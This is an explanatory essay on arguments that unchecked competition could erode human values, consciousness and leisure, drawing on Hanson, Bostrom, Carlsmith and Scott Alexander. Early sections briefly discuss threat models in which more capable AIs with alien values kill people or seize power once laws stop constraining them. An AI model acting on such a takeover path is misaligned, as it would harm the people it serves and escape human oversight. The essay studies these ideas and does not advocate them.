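# The view that unchecked evolution of human values would itself be a catastrophe

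## The argument from human value change, and the reply that accepts it

Most people today think differently about slavery, marriage, religion and work from people who lived a thousand years ago, and there is little reason to expect human values to stop changing. Some philosophers and writers on the long-run future hold that this process could end in catastrophe. They think unchecked competition among humans, or among copies of human minds running on computers, could slowly remove consciousness, leisure or care for others from the world, even without a war or an AI takeover.

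The view usually comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that AI systems much more capable than people would have values unlike ours and would kill everyone. Critics answer that human values also change, and that our distant descendants may be as alien to us as any machine. They conclude that if value change through AI is catastrophic, ordinary human value change must be too. Most people who make this parity argument want to reduce fear of AI, but some readers accept its conclusion about humans.

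### The parity argument in steps

Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, gave the argument its recent form in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. His argument has the following steps.

1. Selection and training give little clue to what a mind will want outside the conditions that formed it. Someone who knew how natural selection works could hardly have predicted that humans would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception.
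2. Few of the things a mind might want involve happiness or anything else of value, and most of them would lead a powerful enough mind to kill weaker ones.
3. Training forms AIs, and future AIs will be far more powerful than people. So they will kill us, and the future they build will contain little of value.
4. Selection and culture will go on changing humans as well, and changed descendants will eventually be far more powerful than anyone who still resembles us.
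5. So our descendants, too, will hold worthless values and kill whoever is weaker.

Steps 1 to 3 follow Hanson's paraphrase of the book, and steps 4 and 5 are his extension of it. He finds the result absurd and says that the book's arguments "prove way too much", so an earlier claim must be false. He suggests three possibilities. Happiness may be common among possible minds. Past training may allow at least some prediction of later wants. And people may keep their influence for a long time, reacting to what their successors do and rewarding some of it, contrary to the book's assumption that all influence comes early.

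A reader who finds the argument's early steps convincing can accept its conclusion about descendants, or at least the part that concerns value, instead of rejecting those steps.

Step 1 can be disputed even in its simplest cases. Falk Lieder, commenting on a January 2026 repost of Hanson's review, argued that a taste for sucralose was predictable because any mind with limited capacity will rely on rough detectors for useful things such as sugar, and a new substance that resembles sugar will trigger them. Erich Grunewald replied that this argument does not extend to peacocks' tails, or to poetry, chess and monasticism. The exchange does not affect the parity between the two kinds of mind, since whatever makes wants predictable in one might do so in the other.

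Hanson also responds to two attempts to distinguish AI value change from human value change. Some people told him that AI values might change faster. He answers that cultural change should be fast too, and that he sees no reason to measure change by clock time rather than by how much the creatures involved experience. That is a fair answer if the question is how much value survives in the end, but it is weaker as a guide to policy, because people alive now have to respond in clock time. Others told him that human desires are less malleable than those of AIs. He sees much less difference than they do, given how much culture already shapes human desires.

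### Carlsmith's reconstruction

The review is short and leaves open what is supposed to be equal between humans and AIs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already laid out the premises of Hanson's wider critique in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024). In Carlsmith's version, Hanson's first premise is that people who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans for two reasons: they think AIs are likelier to murder, overthrow governments and seize property, and likelier to have values whose pursuit would leave the future with roughly zero value. The second premise is that neither belief is true. Hanson concludes that the extra fear of AIs is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

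The argument depends mainly on its second premise, and Carlsmith identifies two reasons Hanson gives for it. One is that AIs will resemble us more than people worried about AI expect, because companies will design them to fill human roles and because laws and social incentives will restrain them. Carlsmith thinks Hanson has not argued for this enough. Training an AI to fit into the human economy need not give it human values, and laws that protect people may stop constraining AIs once AIs hold most of the hard power.

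Hanson's other argument, which Carlsmith takes more seriously, is that future humans will resemble us less than the worriers expect. Hanson says human values have changed dramatically, mostly through competition, accident and economic or technological change, with rational reflection playing a small part. He expects more of the same even without AI. Carlsmith doubts some of the history and suspects that ancient Greeks, given time to reflect, would be less horrified by the present than Hanson supposes. But he grants the premise for the sake of argument. If uncontrolled change would leave a world "utterly valueless from our perspective", he writes, then anyone who cares about the future having value needs to exert more control.

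Carlsmith divides the worry about AI into violence and worthless values, and only the second carries over to humans. The human version of the problem is about whether the future will be good, and it doesn't require believing that our descendants will kill older generations.

### Three replies

A person who fears that machines will have alien values can answer the parity argument by denying the parity, dropping the worry about AI, or accepting that change in human values could be catastrophic too.

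Yudkowsky and Soares deny the parity. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book, they suggest that empathy began as a shortcut. Early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a model, which worked because the brains were alike, and they came to feel some of what they were modeling. An AI lacks this shortcut because it does not start with a humanlike brain. The supplement also gives culture a large part in forming human morals, contrary to Hanson's suspicion that the pair regard it as minor beside DNA, but adds that culture had its effects only through the exact make-up of human brains. Humans and AIs do start from different places, but it is harder to judge how much this difference matters, and Carlsmith takes up that question in a later essay in the same series. A common argument in AI safety holds that if a very powerful agent pursues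 a slightly wrong goal to the extreme, the result is nearly worthless, since two goals can agree in familiar cases and diverge in strange ones. Different humans also start from different places, though closer ones, and Carlsmith asks how close is close enough. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that each person can trust only themselves, as they are at this moment. He says plainly that this is not Yudkowsky's view, but avoiding it requires weakening the argument or adding a factual claim, such as that humans would converge if they reflected.

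Hanson drops the worry, or at least the part that singles out AI. In *AI is Acceleration*, a later essay, he argues that most complaints about AI are complaints about the future in general. Descendants have always changed their values, often against their ancestors' wishes, and have eventually grown strong enough to win most conflicts with them. To prevent this, he writes, ancestors would have to acquire "unprecedented powers over descendants". He had already predicted in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that enough further evolution would produce descendants, biological or artificial, who simply and knowingly value having more descendants. He called this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knew, but still judged that halting evolution would mean giving up too much. Hanson can therefore agree with his opponents about where competition leads while disagreeing about whether to stop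 it.

The remaining reply keeps the worry about AI and extends it to humans. An unsigned comment under Hanson's review explains it with an analogy. Most ways of banging iron together do not make a good engine, but engineers can still change a car's design without breaking the engine. Random changes to the blueprint, however, will surely break it. On this view, values can change a great deal without disaster as long as people who care about good things direct the change, and the danger is change that nobody directs.

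### Drift, selection and endorsement

The engine analogy depends on a distinction that people in the debate often blur. In the broad sense, "value drift" means any change in what a population cares about, whatever its cause and whether or not anyone approves. At least three processes fit that description.

**Random drift** is change by accident. Suppose the three families who kept a village choir going all move away, for unrelated reasons. Twenty years later the village cares less about singing, although caring about it never put anyone at a disadvantage.

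**Selection** is the process by which heritable traits that help their bearers survive or spread become more common. Suppose a law firm promotes the associates who answer email at midnight, who then train new hires to do the same. After a few rounds, most of the firm regards constant availability as part of being a good lawyer. The partners wanted billable hours, and nobody intended to change what lawyers admire.

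**Endorsed change** is change that people approve of once they have learned more and thought it over. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of leaded petrol. Legislators disagreed about government control of industry, but they changed their minds about petrol when it became clear that lead was damaging children's brains, because they already cared about preventing such harm.

Real cases mix these processes. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the end of most slavery partly to the Christian belief that all souls are equal before God. They suggest that this belief also helped Christianity spread by obliging Christians to send missionaries abroad. If they are right, selection helped spread an idea that many people would endorse on reflection, so a value's competitive success does not prove that it is bad.

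Endorsement is also easy to fake in hindsight. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson describes changes in values about work, family and death as the outcome of fights between factions, after which the winners tell stories about why everyone should be pleased. Carlsmith similarly argues that people are nearly always glad to have the values they ended up with, and that a population that wanted to maximise suffering would be glad too. He would rather ask whether the earlier people would approve if they understood. On one traditional account, Aristotle would come to agree that slavery is wrong if someone properly explained why. How much historical value change meets this test is a factual dispute. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson lists changes that many ancients would reject, including the loss of their gods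 and of respect for elders. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that most ancients, on reflection, would endorse most modern attitudes.

People who accept the parity argument's conclusion can welcome endorsed changes in values. They mainly fear selection, because it continually shifts values in a particular direction.

### What selection needs, and why copied minds matter

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes the three requirements for evolution by natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1978. Individuals must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs catch more prey, avoid starvation and raise long-legged cubs, until long legs become common.

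None of these conditions involves genes, and the law firm meets all three if training counts as heredity. Philosophers still argue over whether the theory explains the spread of ideas. They have also found cases in which a population meets the conditions but does not change, because selection keeps a mixture of types in balance. Selection also need not favour ruthlessness. In a passage that a commenter quotes under the repost of Hanson's review, Maarten Boudry points out that dogs satisfy Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made most of them meek and friendly. Which traits spread depends on which ones the environment favours. Humans decide that for dogs, and competition is "unchecked" when nobody decides it.

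Genes and customs usually take generations to spread. Uploads, or ems, could spread much faster. They are hypothetical working copies of human minds that run on computers, and they could be duplicated like any other file. If every upload were copied once a day, a single one could become more than a billion in thirty days, given enough computers. All three of Lewontin's conditions would hold, because uploads would differ, copies would closely resemble their originals, and employers would pay for more copies of some than of others.

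Uploads also test the denial of parity, because they begin with human values. The LessWrong post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes them from AI on this ground, since engineers have to give an AI good values and an upload already has them. But the first upload's values are little evidence of what the billionth will value. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes how digital minds might evolve to focus better, enjoy work more or fear failure more, and lose traits that no longer served a purpose, as whales lost their feet. In a scenario he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they could even cease to be conscious if consciousness did not help them compete.

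Selection is stronger when people have less to spare. People with a surplus can spend it on music or on their grandparents, but people at subsistence who do so may be unable to pay for their own survival. In a Malthusian condition, population grows until average income falls to what people need to survive and reproduce. Income per head rises only while output grows faster than population. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson notes that this has happened in recent centuries because wealth has grown much faster than before, while the possible speed of population growth has hardly changed. He expects it to end once technology can expand populations quickly, as copying would. Wages would then fall to the cost of running a digital worker, well below what a human needs to live. Assadi adds that if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, growth per head must eventually stop anyway.

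### What counts as a catastrophe

"Catastrophe" here means the permanent loss of most of what could have been valuable, with or without extinction. Assadi uses Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers both the end of Earth-originating intelligent life and any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Assadi calls such a loss value erosion when competitive pressure causes it. If consciousness is necessary for anything to matter, a galaxy full of prosperous workers who lack consciousness would be a catastrophe in this sense.

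He distinguishes this from what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. Farming spread in roughly this way, because farmers could feed more people from the same land and tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than foragers, and few foragers would have chosen to farm. But farming did not fix the future permanently, because industry later transformed farming societies.

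Assadi sees two ways in which competition could have more lasting effects. If technology stops advancing, no new revolution will displace the practices that are winning at that point, and they could stay dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change what decision-makers want. If they later gained the power to stop competing and choose their future deliberately, they would choose it with values that competition had already altered.

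## Bostrom's argument that competition among uploads could remove consciousness and leisure

Nick Bostrom made the most detailed early case for fearing selection in "The Future of Human Evolution", which he drafted in 2001 and published in 2004. He also condensed the argument into eleven steps in an appendix to *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper. He argues that human beings could become agents without consciousness or leisure through a series of changes that each benefit whoever makes them, even if no hostile machines are involved.

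### The Panglossian view

Bostrom has two objections to the view that evolution tends towards better things and will go on doing so. He calls this view Panglossian, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. Someone might infer it from the history of life on Earth, which began with simple replicators and eventually produced creatures who fall in love, write music and do science.

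One problem is that Earth may have been lucky. Suppose that life starts on many planets but produces intelligent beings on only one in a billion of them. Everyone able to ask about the history of life will live on one of those lucky planets and see a long record of increasing complexity. They would see the same record if intelligence were almost certain to evolve. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only people who exist can collect the evidence. Bostrom concludes that Earth's history is very weak evidence of a general upward trend. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) raise the same problem for the claim that engineers can surely build intelligence because blind evolution produced it. They also look for evidence that avoids the problem, such as the timing of evolutionary steps and traits that evolved more than once, so the history of life may still be useful evidence.

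Bostrom also objects that a trend can end even if it was no accident, because selection changes when the environment does. Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), illustrates this with an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman began in 1967. Spiegelman put viral RNA on a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. The strands no longer had to make protein coats or infect anything, and the shortest ones copied fastest. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. The experiment shows that selection can remove complexity that no longer helps something reproduce, but it is a poor model of future society because an economy rewards much more than copying speed.

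### Uploads who outsource their thinking

Bostrom calls his first scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers". It begins when people learn to upload their minds and some uploads make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience keeps improving until engineers can isolate a single mental function, such as arithmetic or language, as a module and connect it to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which encourages everyone to adopt the standard.

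Each upload can now do a mental task itself or pay a specialist to do it. *Technology will destroy human nature* quotes a passage in which an upload asks why it should know arithmetic when it can rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts. The upload then asks the same about language, and finally about decisions in its personal life, which "certified executive-modules" could make after scanning its goals. Uploads who insist on thinking for themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans. They may enjoy it, but they pay more for the result, and over time those who outsource outcompete them.

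Eventually the economy consists of modules that trade services with one another, and no group of them amounts to a person or has any experiences. Such a society could contain structures more intelligent than anything alive today. Bostrom later called it "a Disneyland without children".

Bostrom allows that the process might stop early if language, mathematics and planning work well together only when they have been fitted to one another. The most efficient unit could then be a bundle about the size of a human mind. He sees no strong reason to count on this. Human minds evolved in brains that cannot copy their parts or swap them with other brains, and a bundle that suited those limits may not suit computers.

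The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey, in *ems evolve* (2017), distinguishes two ways of losing what matters. People can refuse to lose it in a single step that they can identify, but a long series of small trades is harder to resist. Someone who gives up a millionth of what they care about to double the rest gains from the trade, and may keep making such trades until little remains. McCluskey takes slight comfort from the last trade, since an agent with one valued feature left has no selfish reason to give it up. By then, however, almost everything else is gone, and the agent may no longer be able to judge what that feature is worth.

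### Conscious workers with no time for anything else

In Bostrom's second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds stay whole and conscious. Uploads reproduce by acquiring hardware to run copies of themselves, so an upload's earnings largely determine how many copies it can make. Suppose two uploads are equally skilled, but one spends its evenings with friends and the other spends them working. The second can afford more copies, and those copies inherit its habits.

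Humour, love, games, dancing and parenting helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which is why people enjoy them. Bostrom asks why we should expect these activities to remain useful in this way. In his bleak scenario, the winning way of life is "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. He argues that a world of such lives would lack most of what makes life worth living, even if every worker were conscious, and he does not assume that the workers suffer.

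McCluskey is not very worried by this scenario, because he thinks designers could make minds that enjoy work. That would address the misery, but it would not bring back friendship or art, which some people think are valuable in themselves. McCluskey also points to a subtler risk, which is that even the instructions for valuing fun take up some storage, and a tiny disadvantage can matter after enough rounds of reproduction.

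### Why present comfort might be temporary

Nothing like this seems to be happening now. People in rich countries have more leisure than their ancestors and fewer children, although they could afford to raise more. Bostrom attributes this to an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that human desires no longer match the behavior that would leave the most descendants. Those desires evolved before reliable contraception, when wanting sex was usually enough to produce children.

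In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) expects that if present conditions lasted long enough for people to adapt to them through evolution, people would develop an aversion to contraceptives, a strong desire for large families and perhaps less interest in long education. Cultural change could raise fertility sooner than genetic change. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, have grown despite losing many members, because the average Hutterite woman has nine children. When Bostrom wrote, world population was growing at just over 1% a year and the economy at about 3%, so average income could rise. If groups with very high fertility came to make up most of the population, population could grow as fast as the economy.

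Long human generations and people's lack of interest in maximizing reproduction currently hold this process back. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom puts the minimum gap between generations at about fifteen years. Uploads would not face this delay, and they might even foresee which traits were about to succeed and adopt those traits before rivals could displace them.

Fast copying also weakens the restraint that preferences provide. Most uploads might dislike creating copies who will work for bare subsistence, but a few would not mind, and those few would produce most of the next generation. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, part of a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, one commenter argues that people willing to be copied with almost no assurances about the copy's fate probably exist already, such as egoists who would not regard the copy as themselves. If so, selection could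 begin without a new preference evolving first.

### Whether costly display would preserve art and play

A hopeful reply is that evolution has often produced extravagance. A peacock's tail is a burden, which makes it a credible sign of health, since a sick bird could not sustain one. Human music, wit and art may have spread partly because they reveal qualities that are hard to fake. If uploads also need to prove their worth to one another, such activities might remain useful enough to survive competition.

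Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Much of the extravagance in nature comes from competition for mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying, without mates. Advanced agents may also have less wasteful ways to prove their qualities. A bank deciding whether someone can repay a loan checks their accounts and property records and gives little weight to their watch. Similarly, an auditor could inspect an upload's software or test the upload in a simulation. Finally, extravagant displays need not have any value apart from the signal. At some potlatches, ceremonies on the Pacific coast of North America, rival chiefs competed for status by destroying their own wealth. Future agents might compete in a similarly wasteful way.

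The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more hopeful in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025). He suggests that sexual selection among future minds might favour artistic taste or benevolence, and that selection between groups might favour loyalty and companionship. Bostrom's point about mates weakens the first suggestion but does not affect the second, because uploads would still choose colleagues and trading partners. Audits are the more serious threat to display, since they could satisfy a cautious partner without any show of skill, such as playing the violin.

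### Losing a share and dying out

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for those who remain conscious and keep doing things they enjoy for their own sake. In *Existential Risks* he calls them "hobbyists" and says rivals could outcompete them in a relative sense, where their share of all resources shrinks though they may own more every year, or in an absolute sense, where their possessions shrink until they die out.

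Which of these happens depends largely on property rights. If the law protected everyone's holdings almost perfectly, hobbyists would lose only in the relative sense. Bostrom thinks such protection would be hard to maintain across cosmic distances. Without it, more efficient agents could take over the resources that hobbyists live on.

Bostrom argues that eudaemonic agents' shrinking share of resources could be a disaster even if their population grows, because resources are finite and whatever one kind of agent uses is unavailable to another. If eudaemonic agents ended up with 1% of the reachable universe and agents without consciousness held the rest, there might be more happy people than have ever lived, but 99% of the resources that could have supported such lives would be lost. He says a shrinking share "may or may not qualify" as an existential disaster, depending on how much potential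 is lost. Less is lost if the agents that hold the rest also have some value.

An invented example, which is not Bostrom's, gives an idea of the speeds involved. Suppose eudaemonic agents outnumber their rivals 99 to 1, but their population grows at 90% of the rivals' rate, perhaps because they spend a tenth of their surplus on leisure. Each time the rivals double, the eudaemonic population grows by a factor of 2 to the power 0.9, or about 1.87. The ratio between the groups after *n* rival doublings is therefore

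99 × 2^(−0.1*n*).

The ratio reaches 1 when *n* is 10 × log₂ 99, or about 66. An economy growing by 3% a year doubles roughly every 23 years, so at that pace it would take about 1,500 years to reach an even split. If the rivals doubled every day, it would take about two months.

| Rival doublings | Eudaemonic share | Eudaemonic population compared with the start | Time at 23 years per doubling | Time at one day per doubling |
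|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 33 | 91% | about 900 million times larger | about 760 years | 33 days |
| 66 | about 50% | about 8 × 10¹⁷ times larger | about 1,500 years | 66 days |
| 100 | 9% | about 10²⁷ times larger | 2,300 years | 100 days |
| 133 | 1% | about 10³⁶ times larger | about 3,100 years | 133 days |

The eudaemonic population never falls in this example, but the growth it assumes would require more free resources than any planet could provide. Long before the sixty-sixth doubling, copying would slow to the rate at which new computers could be built, so the change would take at least two months under these assumptions. Once free resources run out, the total population stops growing, and the rivals can expand only by taking resources from others. The eudaemonic population then shrinks as its share falls, unless property rights prevent it.

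A larger initial majority would delay parity surprisingly little. If eudaemonic agents outnumbered their rivals by a million to one, parity would take about 200 doublings, only three times as long as with the original 99-to-1 majority. Narrowing the growth gap would delay parity more. With a 1% gap and the original majority, it would take about 660 doublings, which is 15,000 years at the slower pace but less than two years at the faster one.

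The example assumes that the gap in growth rates persists and that the groups do not mix. The result would change if eudaemonic agents could raise their growth rate when they noticed the trend, or if leisure made them better workers. Whether good values slow down the agents who hold them, especially in a race to settle space, is a separate dispute.

### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom presents both outcomes as possibilities, not predictions. He calls his eleven steps "something like a suggestive narrative" and says they are not a rigorous proof. In the last step, he concludes only that the result may be a disaster if no single power comes to coordinate the world and future conditions do not favour the activities we value. He argues for agnosticism about where unguided evolution leads, and mainly criticises the confidence of people who assume it leads somewhere good.

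That uncertainty could still matter for policy. The process might take a very long time, but Bostrom thinks it could be difficult or impossible to stop once started, so early choices may determine the outcome. His remedy is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. People can accept his diagnosis without accepting the remedy. McCluskey finds it hard to disagree with Bostrom's cautious wording but sees little urgency about changes that come after uploading.

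### The restatement in *Superintelligence*

Chapter 11 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) returns to these scenarios as one possible result of a world with many competing powers. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 18*, employers in such a world could copy a worker for a short task and switch the copy off afterwards, and they might prefer minds that like serving them. The chapter repeats the warning that good traits that evolved in the past may not survive selection in new circumstances.

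Bostrom also pays closer attention in the book to who makes the decisions. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a section of that chapter, Bostrom (2014) points out that emotions would be easy to adjust in a digital mind. The workers' owner would choose their moods, and an owner who wanted to maximise returns would choose the most productive moods. Asking how a person today would feel about working constantly is therefore misleading. Surveys that find most people fairly happy don't help much either, because a mood that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit modified uploads.

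Bostrom gives the example of cheerfulness, which may have spread because it made people seem healthy and well liked, and so attracted friends. If so, people are happier than efficient work requires, and the extra happiness might disappear once moods no longer impressed anyone. Perhaps the best worker in most jobs is one who anxiously fears mistakes. In Bostrom's optimistic case, virtual mountain palaces are cheap and uploads need not fall ill. If "joyful eagerness" turned out to be the most productive state, their economy could be close to paradise. He says nobody knows which case is right.

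Robin Hanson was optimistic in the reading group's discussion. He wrote that uploads might be poor in the sense of having to work long hours, but they would have no pain, hunger or cold unless they wanted them, and their surroundings would look luxurious to us. Another participant replied that uploads who cared about their surroundings would lose out to those who didn't, at least where caring distracted from work. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because a pleasant room need not distract anyone, and selection would not favor removing a trait that has no disadvantage.

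The chapter goes further and considers an economy in which pleasure and pain disappear. An artificial agent might act on explicit calculations of how good each outcome would be, with nothing that corresponds to feeling. The workers in this economy might not be conscious at all. Bostrom thinks this is most likely for AI that engineers build from scratch, but uploads could reach the same point through repeated modifications that made them less and less like brains.

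### Whether capable work needs consciousness

The drudgery scenario can happen even if every capable mind is conscious, but the outsourcing scenario requires that minds without consciousness can do competitive work and cost no more than conscious ones. This requirement is the weakest step in Bostrom's argument, and theories of consciousness conflict on whether it holds.

*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes computational functionalism, the view that performing the right kind of computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. On this view, a faithful upload would be conscious, and it could lose consciousness only if it stopped performing those computations. Whether competition would remove them depends on whether they are useful, and some of the leading candidates appear to be. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that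 act on their own, lists theories that connect consciousness with monitoring one's own perceptions, or with learning from feedback and choosing actions to suit goals. If one of these theories is right, an economy that needs such abilities would preserve consciousness, though perhaps in minds very unlike ours.

The fact that consciousness is useful in humans does not prove that it is necessary. In *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), the philosopher Vincent Müller accepts that conscious experience is one cause of human action, but he knows of no argument that intelligent action requires a conscious agent. Similarly, a horse moves with its legs, but movement does not require legs, since cars move on wheels.

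Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, suggest why animals might need experiential awareness, which they define as the ability to keep track of what is real and present. Early animals reacted to threats automatically. Mammals later evolved the ability to imagine possible futures, but they used the same brain circuits for imagining as for seeing, and those circuits still triggered the automatic reactions. An animal that fled from every predator it imagined would not survive long, so it had to distinguish imagined predators from real ones. They argue that a machine without such reflexes would not need experiential awareness and could become arbitrarily intelligent without it.

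This fits Bostrom's suggestion that uploads might lose consciousness as they became less like brains, since an unmodified upload would inherit the old reflexes. But the argument covers less than its conclusion suggests, because the pair define awareness as a distinction between the present and other times, which they regard as only one part of consciousness. A robot that plans its route also has to distinguish the obstacle in front of it from obstacles it is only considering, even if it has no reflexes.

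Competition might help to preserve consciousness. Schwitzgebel discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Susan Schneider that superintelligent AI might not be conscious because everything would come easily to it. People drive a familiar route with little conscious thought and concentrate when the road is blocked, and a mind that found every task easy might never have to concentrate. Schwitzgebel replies that rivals of similar ability would keep life difficult. If demanding tasks require consciousness, selection could favour it in the conditions Bostrom fears. Selection would be less likely to preserve consciousness in the workers of the drudgery scenario, because people learn to do repetitive jobs like theirs automatically.

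Integrated information theory raises a different problem because it holds that consciousness depends on how the parts of a physical system affect one another, whatever the system computes. In *Consciousness* (2014), the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch conclude that a digital computer would experience "next to nothing" even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that, on this theory, two networks can do the same job and still differ in consciousness. It also reports a challenge from the philosopher David Chalmers, who has asked why an ordinary computer would not have at least some consciousness.

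If Tononi and Koch are right, people would lose consciousness at the moment of uploading, without the long process of outsourcing that Bostrom describes. Employers would notice no difference, and the uploads would go on saying that they were conscious. McCluskey considers this the most urgent case, because uploads could multiply so much faster than biological humans that nobody could safely wait to act until they were 1% of the population. A slightly more efficient variant of an existing upload would leave plenty of time to react.

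AI systems already do a good deal of paid intellectual work, so they provide some evidence about whether such work requires consciousness. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that one group of researchers checked AI systems against indicators drawn from several theories and judged that none was a strong candidate for consciousness. Chalmers put the chance that language models of the time were conscious below 10%. If those judgements are right, at least some skilled work doesn't require consciousness. But both date from 2023, and AI systems have become far more capable since. The researchers also saw no obvious technical barrier to building systems that have many of the indicators, and Chalmers gave considerably higher odds to more advanced successors. The features they described may be the same ones engineers would add to make AI more useful, in which case making AI more competent could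 also make it conscious.

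## Alexander's argument that competition destroys whatever it does not reward

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thinks the process behind Bostrom's upload scenarios is already at work in markets, governments and universities. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), he calls this process Moloch, after the ancient god who in legend granted victory in war to people who burned their children. He argues that competition, when intense enough, destroys everything it does not reward, and that technology is removing the obstacles that have so far prevented this.

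### How a trap closes

Alexander imagines a few rats arriving on an island full of food. They have time to eat, lounge about and make art. Each has a dozen children, who each have a dozen more, until the island holds ten thousand rats and can feed no more. From then on, some rats in every generation starve. One sect gives up art and spends the time looking for food, so slightly fewer of its members die. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any group that revives it soon dies out. Rats who have fewer children to prevent overcrowding, or who eat fewer nuts so that the supply will last, die out too.

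This can happen even if no rat dislikes art. Alexander calls such situations multipolar traps. One competitor gains an advantage by giving up something they all value, and the others must do the same or lose their place to those who do. Once everyone has given it up, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but they have lost what they valued. A clothing manufacturer who would like to pay better wages is in this position if doing so would let cheaper competitors put him out of business.

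Alexander's fourteen examples are not all alike. In one, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter for a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If everyone runs one, each farm earns $700, but an owner who then switches his filter off earns $999 and leaves the others with $699. The rest soon switch theirs off too.

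The fish farmers always want clean water but can't get it while each acts alone, and they would go back to using filters at once if someone enforced a rule. In the rat example, by contrast, no rat is left by the end who wants to make art. Artir, who writes the blog Nintil, makes a related complaint in a reply to Alexander, asking which values anyone sacrifices in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Only cases like the rats' support the claim that competition changes what a population cares about. The fish farm bears on the claim indirectly, since people in such a trap may be unable to stop selection even while they dislike where it is going.

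### Four restraints and how technology weakens them

If competition always worked as it does on the island, art and leisure would have disappeared long ago. Alexander gives four reasons why they haven't: spare resources, physical limits, the fact that markets and elections reward satisfying people, and coordination.

Alexander compares the present to the period after a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor. The first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, until faster breeders arrive and finish it. Hanson had already described the present as a temporary exception in *This is the Dream Time* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that wealth lets rich people live long and happily while acting on false beliefs and on values that don't help them survive or reproduce. He thinks this cannot last. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of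 about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms to produce it with. He expects fast-growing groups to bring back the Malthusian condition unless strong central controls prevent it.

Hanson expects people in that world to be "basically happy". Alexander calls it a nightmare and notes that Hanson does not. In *dreamtime drift* (2024), Hanson admits he had not thought much about how hard and painful the return to adaptive behavior might be. Alexander expects it to come much sooner than a million years from now, once people can copy minds.

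Physical limits also restrain competition. A slave owner who stopped feeding his slaves or letting them sleep would get less work out of them, so even a purely greedy owner has some reason to treat them better. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient owners often paid slaves wages or let them buy their freedom, because an owner cannot easily tell whether someone doing skilled work is trying hard. Moes thought slavery in the American South was an inefficient exception. Nintil replies that most economic historians, following Robert Fogel, now think it was efficient. That correction makes Alexander's conclusion bleaker, since it means extreme cruelty was profitable even without modern technology. Alexander expects technology to remove more of the remaining limits, through drugs that replace sleep or suppress stress and devices that track runaways.

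Kaj Sotala had made a broader version of this point two years earlier. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, he applies the lesson of Spiegelman's shrinking RNA to human traits, many of which are useful only because of some limit. Individuality, for example, could disappear if people learned to connect their brains directly, because groups that merged into a single mind might coordinate much better than separate people and put them at a disadvantage. He also worries that people who could edit their desires would keep giving in to the temptation to make themselves a little happier, until they did nothing but enjoy being happy. Selection would work against this, however, since someone in permanent bliss would earn little and make few copies of themselves.

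Markets and elections restrain competition because companies need willing customers and workers, and politicians need votes. Alexander's example is an Ethiopian coffee plantation that sells to Americans. It would sacrifice almost anything for a small advantage, but it has to produce good coffee and offer jobs that people will take. This protection fails if a new pesticide raises yields and makes customers ill without their knowing why. It also fails if a baby boom leaves five people competing for each job, or if someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply. And it never covered a rare bird on the plantation that neither the customers nor the workers care about. Alexander expects machines to replace more and more workers until most people have nothing to sell and no money to spend. He also expects propaganda to improve faster than people's resistance to it, which would weaken elections.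 Some researchers have begun to look for such effects in AI systems, including Batu El and James Zou, whose 2025 paper on language models competing for audiences is the subject of Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*

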